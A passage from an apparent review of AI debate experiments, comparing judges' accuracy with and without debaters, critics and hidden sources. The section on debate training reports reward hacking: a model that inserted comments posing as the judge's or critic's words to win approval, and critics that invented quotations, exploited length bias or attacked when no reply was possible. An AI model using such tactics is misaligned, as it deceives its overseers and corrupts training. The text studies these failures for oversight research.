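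The choice of questions would put the searching judge at a disadvantage. HARD questions are those that most readers got wrong when given 45 seconds. Michael and colleagues also removed questions that one or two sentences could settle, where search should work best. An ordinary sample of questions would give a fairer estimate of how much debate adds.

Experiments could also test a search tool that retrieves the same number of passages related to answer A as to answer B, with no debater trying to win. This would separate the benefit of seeing evidence for both answers from the benefit of having someone look hard for it. In the story about Ines, a search for "fever" would probably find the page that gives the tenth day, but it might miss the page where she counts to nine, because that page may not mention fever. A debater who has read the whole story can connect the two pages.

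The 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues comes close to this control, because some judges had only the story to search for evidence, while others also had quotes chosen by writers on both sides. Of the terms in the sum at the start of this section, selection by opponents helped judges but argument did not.

However, the judges with quotes could also search the story. The judges were hurried people scrolling through a text in 2022. A current model with a search tool could run dozens of queries and read the results carefully, so it might find most of the evidence the debaters had picked out. More of the gain would then come from search, and less from the debaters' selection.

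## What happens when nothing is hidden from the judge

In a hidden-story experiment, the blind and full-access judges differ only in whether they can read the story. If there is no story, or if everyone can read it, both judges see the same material and get the same score. The floor and the ceiling are then both the score the judge gets by answering directly, and debate has to beat that score. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran their full-access test only on tasks with a hidden article.

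Suppose a judge scores 85 percent by answering directly and 75 percent after a debate. If the direct answers came from reading a story that the debate judge could not see, the debate did well to come within ten points. If both judges saw everything, the debate did harm, because the judge would have scored higher without it. The performance gap recovered is undefined in the second case, because the blind and full-access scores are equal.

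Debate can still help a real judge by supplying facts the judge never learned or pointing out something it missed, such as a sign error in a calculation.

Two other upper reference points are a perfect score, less any errors in the answer key, and the stronger model's own accuracy. The second isn't a strict limit, because a judge may know some things that the debaters don't.

### Tests with older models

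Before settling on hidden stories, Khan and colleagues tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge. Two copies of GPT-4 argued for different answers, and a third copy judged. The questions came from ten benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of school and college exam questions. Debate did worse than direct answering on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models.

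The comparison was strict because debate had to beat GPT-4's best score from answering each benchmark alone in four ways, with and without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. Taking the best of several noisy scores slightly favours direct answering, since the top score is partly luck. The benchmarks were also fairly easy. GPT-4 could answer more than 70 percent of the questions in each without help, so debate had few mistakes to correct.

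Khan and colleagues therefore also tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40 percent. They report only an informal impression that the debaters knew too little science to argue persuasively and so could not help the judge.

Debaters with the wrong answer often conceded or admitted to errors in their own argument. This didn't necessarily make the judge's task easy, because the debaters and the judge were the same model. On questions that the judge would get wrong, the debater defending the right answer probably thought its side was false, and its concessions would confirm the judge's mistakes.

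Khan and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 as the debaters. Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected it was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit, and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

Kenton and colleagues ran a more systematic test on five text tasks, with the same debaters and judges as on their hidden-article tasks. Three were MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA. In the fourth, the judge chose between two short programs that computed different answers to a school mathematics problem. The fifth, PrOntoQA, used logic puzzles built from statements such as "Fae is a cat". The researchers made its wrong options by negating some of the statements in correct chains of reasoning.

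| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. The gain for GPT-3.5 is doubtful, since it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged debates about college-level questions with pictures, and the difference from direct answering was again not significant (p = 0.11).

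On the same five text tasks, debate beat the assigned form of consultancy. A study that reported only this comparison would have made debate look successful, although most of the judges would have done as well or better on their own.

Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate when the articles were hidden from it, but with nothing hidden, its accuracy hardly depended on which models debated. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the debaters when it can see the evidence itself.

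The researchers also read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often even after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning. The 12 TruthfulQA failures were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer, and in two the judge was inattentive.

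### GPQA with and without the explanation

Kenton and colleagues used GPQA in two forms. In one, nothing is hidden from the judge, and in the other, only the debaters can read an expert's explanation of the correct answer. A judge working alone without the explanation gets the same input in both, so its score is the one to beat in the first form and the blind baseline in the second.

Asking the same questions with and without an explanation that only the debaters can see is a good way to measure how much of debate's benefit comes from hidden text. If debate helps only when the debaters have an explanation to quote, they are mainly passing it on to the judge. However, Kenton and colleagues' significance tests pool all the tasks of each type, so we can't use them to tell whether this is true for GPQA alone.

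In the second form, the full-access ceiling measures whether the judge can match an explanation to an answer, which is much easier than answering the question. For example, a question might ask whether heating a certain bromide with a bulky base gives mainly an alkene or an ether. The explanation says that the base is too bulky to attack the carbon, so it removes a proton instead and the product is the alkene. Someone who has never studied chemistry can read this and choose the alkene.

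The expert who explained the GPQA answer started from that answer, so the explanation is close to an answer key. A judge who reads it should score near 100 percent, even on problems far beyond the judge's own ability. That score is a ceiling for someone who has been told the answer and why it is right, not an estimate of what a competent judge could do with all the relevant science. A QuALITY story is different because its author wrote it without the question in mind, and a reader still has to work out the answer.

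When the source states the correct answer, the debater defending that answer can quote it directly, while the opponent has to defend a wrong answer using a text written to refute it. If debate then closes most of the gap between the judge's accuracy without the source and with full access, the debaters may have done little more than pass on the stated answer.

A textbook chapter on the relevant chemistry would be a better hidden source, because it would contain the facts but not the answer. A judge with full access would still have to apply those facts. Researchers could instead hide nothing and use the accuracy of specialists as the ceiling.

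### A critic who may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found clearer benefits with newer models and a different kind of debate. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether the solution is correct and explains why. The two then exchange further arguments, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The judge sees the problem and the solution throughout, and neither model has to defend a position it thinks is false. The study compared this debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

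The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model has to infer a rule from example grids and use it to produce a new grid, which must be exactly right. Running the code or comparing the grids shows whether a solution is correct.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with the share of its identifications that are right. If 74 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 74 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 43 out of 100, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

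The last two columns of the table give gains in macro-F1 points. The final column compares a judge who sees the solution and the critic's first message with one who sees only the solution. This is the closest equivalent to comparing debate with direct answering.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Full debate over open consultancy | Critic's first message over solution only |
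|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

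The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain over consultancy in the first row fell to 7.3 points, so the successful pairings gained between about 7 and 16 points.

The critic's first message accounted for all of this gain. Removing the later arguments made no measurable difference in the successful pairings, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Extra rounds had also added little in the hidden-story experiments.

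The critic's effect depended on the judge. Qwen3.5-35B had been approving too many solutions. With the critic's first message, it approved 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong ones and about as many of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many. Its approval of right solutions rose by 33 points, but it also approved 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. If developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, wrongly approved solutions do more damage than wrongly rejected ones, because they reward the model for bad work.

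### When the critic helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

A pairing can fail even when the critic solves more problems than the judge, as the last two rows of the table show. It can also fail when the critic is better at checking solutions than at writing them, which was true in all five pairings. In the two that failed, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge did. Its macro-F1 was slightly lower than the judge's for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points higher for the smaller Qwen pair.

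To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 78 to 100 percent of the reviewed verdicts in every format. In the others, they did so less often after seeing a critic's message. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67 percent with the solution alone to 16 percent with the critic's first message. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61 to 25 percent. The samples are small, but these drops are much larger than the margins of error, which are 10 to 13 points.

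*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case of each kind. One problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, and a given sum of subtree sizes, *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested an input that would expose the mistake. The judge then worked through *n* = *s* = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

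In the other case, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero. The code had no such rule, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Five pairings are too few to separate the two requirements, since both held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures. The successes also involved the most capable judges, so general ability could explain both.

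The first requirement also follows almost arithmetically from the scores. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. A judge that ends up about as good as the critic has gained roughly the critic's original lead. Much like the full-access score in a hidden-story experiment, the critic's score in these experiments indicates how much the judge can gain.

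The judge did about as well as it would have by copying the critic's verdict. The critics were free to say what they believed. When they were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution and seldom invented an objection to a good one. The results therefore show that a judge can benefit from an honest and more capable critic, but not whether it can resist a dishonest one. Researchers could test this by having critics attack correct solutions and counting how often the judge still approves them.

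### How good is the judge alone?

Elasky and colleagues also varied the judge and its prompt while keeping the same solutions and arguments. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and verify the solution independently. The simpler prompt left these out. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, and the researchers calculated the gains from unrounded scores.

| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
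|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate appears to help less in the lower rows because the judge does better without a critic, while the debate scores barely change. About half of the 14-point gain in the first row came from a prompt that made the judge too suspicious of correct solutions. When nothing is hidden, a poorly prompted judge can make any form of assistance look good, so researchers need to put as much effort into improving the judge's unaided score as into the debate.

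A simpler prompt lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20B as a judge in every format, partly because it more often gave its verdict in an unreadable form. Debate gave this judge no significant benefit with either prompt.

In the last two rows, the judge is as capable as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy by 3.3 points with the original prompt, but the 1.9-point gain with the simpler prompt was not significant. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had mostly found that debate made judges worse when they were as capable as the debaters. The difference may be due to the format, because a critic who is free to agree gives the judge a second opinion, while a debater with an assigned side argues for it regardless of the evidence.

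The benefit doesn't seem to come just from giving the judge more to read. On the programming problems, using two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, made no significant difference for Qwen3.5-35B and lowered the macro-F1 of Qwen3-4B by 5.6 points.

The answer key can also distort the comparison. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges approved 90 percent of the supposedly wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the start and end dates. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge approved them, and the verdict counted as an error. An automated review found problems in 646 of the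 tasks.

### Unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges on facts that few people know. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant chose a statement before and after reading one debate.

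There was no source text and no system for verifying quotes. The debaters knew more than the judge and could still help by supplying facts, much as they do in hidden-story experiments, but here nothing stopped them from making facts up.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028), but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3 to 48.8 percent). Each judge answered the same question twice, so the result doesn't depend on comparing different people or questions.

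The starting score of 41.3 percent, though, is worse than guessing between the two statements. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, and the group as a whole happened to start low. If everyone had discarded their first answer and guessed again, accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent, so the debates need to explain only about half of the 16-point gain. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, which puts the margin of error on the final score at about ten points either way, a range that includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

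The results are more reassuring for another group in the same study, who read a debate and then discussed it with others. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0 to 63.0 percent, and the discussion added nothing. They started near even odds, so guessing again can't explain the rise. However, this group's gain alone was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges:

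| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

Most of these models could already answer the questions, so they had much less room to improve than the people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose only 5.6 points, but that removed 37 percent of its errors, compared with 28 percent for the human judges. Limited room to improve doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3-4B became less accurate, although Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be chance. Gemma-3-4B fell to the level of guessing. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, had also done worse with a debate than without one.

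Carro and colleagues then tried to make the models more like the human participants by instructing them to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. This changed which models benefited. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9, both significant gains, while GPT-5.2 barely changed. Knowing only which model is the judge therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will judge well.

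### The critic condition in other studies

Nobody seems to have tested Elasky and colleagues' two requirements directly on other models or tasks. Carro and colleagues cite the finding, but they used general benchmark rankings to establish that the debaters were stronger. A direct test would measure how well the debaters and judges classify the statements in question, and how often the judges check an argument before accepting it.

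The older results are compatible with the requirements. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged itself, the debaters had no advantage over the judge. Gemma 7B faced much stronger debaters but may have been unable to check their claims. The failures on logic puzzles fit too, because the judge had often seen the correct objection and still reasoned badly. But this agreement is weak evidence, because whenever a stronger debater fails to help, one can say afterwards that the judge must not have checked. Elasky and colleagues also warn that their condition doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides, where a debater's position doesn't show what it believes.

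Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a harder case for debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave very difficult exam questions, including some from GPQA, to pairs of strong models and kept 620 that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly. Two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, then answered these questions with different kinds of help. In the researchers' own method, disagreement resolution, the models advising the judge look for where they disagree and may change their answers.

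| What the judge does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers alone | 19.6% |
| Reads a debate | 49.2% |
| Reads two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Reads a disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Picks one adviser's original answer at random | 50% |
| Always follows the adviser that is right more often | 64.6% |

The apparent 30-point gain in accuracy from debate came from reducing the list of options to two. One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge could get the same result by tossing a coin between them. On average the arguments added nothing, but results varied by task. GPT-4o-mini scored 64 and 69 percent on GPQA with the two pairs of advisers, better than a coin toss, but only 35 and 33 percent on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder and broader test.

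Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted all but two of the 607 answers they agreed on. The score of 62.1 percent therefore mostly measures how well two strong models resolve their disagreements. It is still slightly below what a judge would score by always following the better adviser.

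The advisers in this study were far better than the judges at answering the questions, yet judges did no better than chance with debate. This is compatible with Elasky and colleagues' result, because this study included only questions on which the advisers disagreed, which removes the signal that made their critic useful. A critic who sometimes agrees gives the judge information by disagreeing. If the advisers disagree on every question, the judge can't use the disagreement itself to work out which of them is right and has to rely entirely on the arguments.

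The remaining evidence comes from training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested a weakened judge, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off and its visible response limited to fewer than 50 words. Extra turns of debate helped more with this judge than with the normal one. This fits the idea that debate is most useful when the debaters are clearly better than the judge, but the study did not measure whether the critic classified answers better than the judge or whether the judge checked the critic's claims.

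## Whether hidden-text results carry over to capability gaps

The judge in a hidden-source experiment lacks a text, but oversight researchers worry about judges who would lack skill or knowledge, a gap that handing over a document could not fix. The researchers who hid stories from their judges knew this and gave reasons for using the design anyway.

Khan and colleagues describe three ways to set up a debate, each with its own baseline. If the debaters are more capable than the judge, debate has to beat the judge's accuracy alone. If the debaters' only advantage is having read more than the judge, the baseline is consultancy. If everyone is the same model and sees the same material, debate has to beat that model's accuracy without a debate. For models up to GPT-4-Turbo, they recommend hiding a QuALITY story from a judge as capable as the debaters.

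### The case for transfer

When the text is hidden, the judge has to rely on the debaters. A judge that knows enough to attempt the question can ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge, in which case the experiment shows little about debate. A person overseeing a system that knows far more than they do can't do this. Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story therefore comes closer to judging systems "much more knowledgeable than oneself" than the earlier experiments, in which judges could skim the story.

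Hiding the story also lets an adviser withhold evidence, as human consultants did in about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. The same problem can arise outside fiction. An AI adviser with a chemist's knowledge could leave out the one side reaction that makes a procedure dangerous, but an opponent with the same knowledge would have a reason to mention it. Michael and colleagues compare this to common-law courts, where each side's lawyer is supposed to bring out what the other side would rather omit. Critics of those courts complain that the more skilful or better-funded side has an advantage. That complaint wouldn't apply to two copies of the same model, since they would be evenly matched, but Michael and colleagues leave open whether weighing two opposing accounts reliably leads to the truth.

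Some real sources are also too large for anyone to read. Michael and colleagues point out that their stories were far too long to fit into a debate, and that the same is true of the evidence on hard scientific questions. AI agents now provide a clearer example. According to the blog post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, which makes quick human judgments impractical. A reviewer could understand any page of such a record but could not read all of it. Hidden-source experiments reproduce this problem at a much smaller scale, since the stories have about 7,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach would work with much larger bodies of evidence, such as the scientific literature.

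Their remaining reasons are practical. When the judge's only handicap is a missing text, researchers can use the best available model as the judge. This mattered in 2023 because weaker models were easily misled by trivial features of an argument. If only the best models could judge, there were no stronger models to act as debaters. Anthropic's researchers also chose to study information gaps that year. They thought capability gaps were closer to the eventual problem, but expected information gaps to be easier to study with the models they had.

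Long stories also give both debaters material to argue with, because they usually contain lines that seem to support the tempting wrong answer. On exam questions, by contrast, a model told to defend a wrong answer often concedes.

These practical reasons are now much weaker. Elasky and colleagues found pairs of current models in which the weaker one judged well enough to benefit from a stronger critic. Their critics were free to agree, so none had to defend a hopeless answer. Because researchers can now study capability gaps directly, an experiment that hides the source is justified only if it resembles a real oversight problem.

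### The case against

A judge who hasn't been shown a story could understand it if they read it. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run differences between people and superhuman AI to include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they want experiments to use gaps like these as well.

Suppose two debaters disagree about a mathematical proof. One quotes a theorem from a textbook, and software confirms that the quote is exact. The other replies that the theorem requires uniform convergence, which this series lacks. A judge who doesn't know what uniform convergence is can't tell whether the objection is right. The whole textbook would help this judge only after months of study. In the story about Ines, by contrast, a judge who sees the page about the fever immediately understands why it matters.

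Quote verification may be hard to reproduce outside hidden-text experiments. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, and expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. These tools can settle only some claims. A program can test whether an equation holds for a million values, but it can't check whether an experiment was badly designed. The judge also has to interpret whatever the tools confirm, and an ordinary reader can usually do this for a story but often can't for a technical argument.

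A model can't quote a source for much of what it has learned. Khan and colleagues call this "parametric knowledge", which training stores in the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings. A model may have learned from thousands of examples that a certain kind of code tends to fail under heavy load, but be unable to cite any of them. An opponent with the same training may agree or disagree, but neither can show the judge a passage. Carro and colleagues' debates on obscure facts were of this kind.

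Long arguments can also hide where a mistake is. Michael and colleagues recount experiments from 2020 in which Barnes and Christiano, then at OpenAI, had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could build an argument from so many small steps that, although both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. If honest arguments can be just as long and complicated, the judge can't tell the two apart.

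Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates. That may be because of the task, since an honest debater can usually answer a false claim about a story with a passage that contradicts it. Michael and colleagues hope that judges who get lost will at least report low confidence, and Khan and colleagues' human judges mostly did this well. Keeping only the debate verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions and raised accuracy to 94 percent. But those judges knew they were missing the text, whereas someone who lacks a skill may not notice that they have misunderstood an argument.

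Judges in hidden-story experiments also start without an opinion, since they know nothing about the characters. A judge who can see the problem usually forms a view and may hold on to it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a test in which researchers trained a critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for its own verdict, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing a weaker judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. The second problem is less likely with a judge who has never seen the story.

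Khan and colleagues turned to hidden stories after debate had failed to help on most of the tasks they tried with nothing hidden. Their result shows that debate works on at least one kind of task. It would be stronger evidence about debate in general if they had chosen the task for its importance before testing debate on it.

### Four combinations of access and ability

To check these arguments against the evidence, we can sort experiments by whether the judge could see everything and whether it was as capable as the debaters. In some of the newest experiments, the judge is less capable than the debaters but can see everything. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker open models as judges, on programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. In *Research update: RL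 on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained models through debates about competition mathematics.

| | Judge about as capable as the debaters | Judge less capable than the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| **Source hidden** | Michael and colleagues, people judging people; Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo judging itself. Can show whether debate gets evidence to a judge who could have used the source. | Kenton and colleagues, weaker judges on hidden articles. Can show whether a weaker judge can use evidence that stronger debaters select. |
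| **Nothing hidden** | Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 on ten benchmarks; Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro judging itself. Can show whether arguing helps a model catch its own mistakes. | Kenton and colleagues, weaker judges on text tasks; Elasky and colleagues; Carro and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues; Gould and colleagues; Wells and colleagues; *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Can show whether debate helps on questions that are hard for the judge. |

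Some hidden-source experiments, including those by Arnesen and colleagues and by Adhikari and Lapata, don't fit in the table because the judge was more capable than the debaters. They can show that debate conveys information, but not that a judge can cope with debaters who reason better than it does.

The bottom right cell is the one that matters for supervising more capable systems. Results from the top left cell would be good evidence about it if changing the row and the column made little difference to the results.

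Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study is the best test of this because it used the same debaters for every combination of hidden or visible text and weaker or equally capable judge. With the articles hidden, debate helped every judge but the weakest, including Gemini 1.5 Pro judging itself. With nothing hidden, it helped only GPT-3.5, and that gain was doubtful. A hidden text was therefore a better predictor of a benefit from debate than a weaker judge was. Kenton and colleagues write that strong evidence for debate would have been a clear lead over direct answering, or even a score as high as judges reach with the article, and that they found neither.

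The rows also used mostly different questions, so the tasks could explain part of the difference. Only GPQA appeared in both, and its hidden text was too close to an answer key to test transfer fairly. A better experiment would use the same questions in both rows and vary how capable the judges are.

Results in the bottom right cell appear better with newer models. Debate clearly helped in some of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, and Gould and colleagues report that selecting the proposals most likely to win a debate made the proposals more accurate. But these successes don't confirm the hidden-story results, because Elasky and colleagues' judges gained from a better critic's opinion, while judges of story debates gained mainly from well-chosen passages. A system could give good opinions but choose passages badly, or the reverse.

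Extra rounds of debate added little in the hidden-story experiments and in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but this result now looks less general. Gould and colleagues found that extra rounds do help when developers optimise a model against a judge so hard that the model starts to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the same finding with a weakened judge. The story experiments mostly used models not trained to win debates, so they could easily have missed this effect.

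I would therefore not use a judge's success with hidden stories to predict that it can follow arguments beyond its ability. A failure is more informative, because a judge that can't use a plain quotation from a story, like the weakest model in Kenton and colleagues' study, is unlikely to do better when it also has to follow a scientific argument.

### Ceilings without a source

When the judge already has all the material, researchers need another ceiling. The most direct one is a set of expert labels, as in the original sandwiching design. This works only while there are experts who are better than the judge and reliable enough for their labels to serve as the answer key.

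Another option is to use the stronger model's own accuracy as the ceiling. In Kenton and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 84 percent of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71 percent of the questions with pictures. If a weaker judge scores 70 percent alone and 77 percent after a debate, and the stronger model scores 84 percent, debate has closed half of the gap.

When the stronger model's accuracy is the reference point, a judge can reach it by accepting whatever that model says. The judge would then recover 100 percent of the gap without any oversight. The stronger model's accuracy is therefore better read as the score for blind trust, which useful oversight should exceed.

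Developers who want to use debate for training can compare the resulting model with one trained on verified answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each final answer and rewards the model only if the answer is correct. The same model trained on a judge's verdicts should usually do worse, because the judge makes mistakes. The difference in performance shows how much those mistakes matter.

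RLVR needs problems with checkable answers, where developers need a judge least. For tasks such as open-ended research, the blog post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests training with smaller models, keeping a more powerful judge out of the training, and treating its verdicts as ground truth. That judge could share the smaller models' blind spots, in which case the ceiling would contain the same errors as the scores compared with it.

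### Debate training measured against verified answers

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, uses an RLVR ceiling. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a smaller model that they did not train. It could solve 66.7 percent of the held-out problems. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

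In the debates, the same model played two roles. As proposer it wrote a solution, and as critic it wrote a short critique of that solution. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with RLVR:

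| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 1 | 77.3% |

With the unrounded scores, the performance gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45 percent

All three accuracies are for the trained model solving problems alone, as in weak-to-strong generalization, whereas the story experiments measured the judge's accuracy. The 45 percent therefore can't be compared with the 62 percent that GPT-4-Turbo recovered as a judge of story debates.

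The whole gap is less than five points, so the ratio is sensitive to small errors in either peak. Debate would have recovered 23 percent of the gap if its peak were at the lower end of its 95 percent interval, or 66 percent if the RLVR peak were instead at the lower end of its own interval. The intervals are also too narrow, as the researchers acknowledge, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. There was only one RLVR run, so it can't show how much the ceiling varies between runs.

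RLVR is not a strict upper limit either. The RLVR-trained model earned much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones, and its accuracy on new ones fell when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. A ceiling set by training on a small set of problems could therefore be too low, like one set by a careless reader in a story experiment.

Comparing peaks probably understates the practical benefit of debate. Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while the model's real accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that posed as the judge's or critic's words. This happened in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so they could easily miss the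 72.6 percent peak.

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers then capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. This easily swayed the judge, even though it could see the problem and solution. Software like the quote checker in the story experiments could catch the invented quotations, but it couldn't determine whether an accurately quoted line contains a mathematical error.

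Wells and colleagues used a similar design with smaller models. They trained Qwen3-30B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They expected RLVR to set the ceiling and open consultancy, which has no critic, to set the floor. Debate fell between the two, as they had predicted. When they replaced the judge with a copy of Qwen3-30B, the methods were no longer clearly separated. The new judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add.

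The result comes from one run per method, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. After about 50 training steps in the longer debates, the weaker judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer and then attacked in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

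The two studies therefore disagree about whether debate protects the judge. The DeepMind researchers think the difference is partly due to the problems used. Qwen3-30B could solve most of the MATH problems before training, and they suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. The word limits may also matter, since the DeepMind critic exploited the judge too until the researchers restricted it.

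### Rewarding the truth

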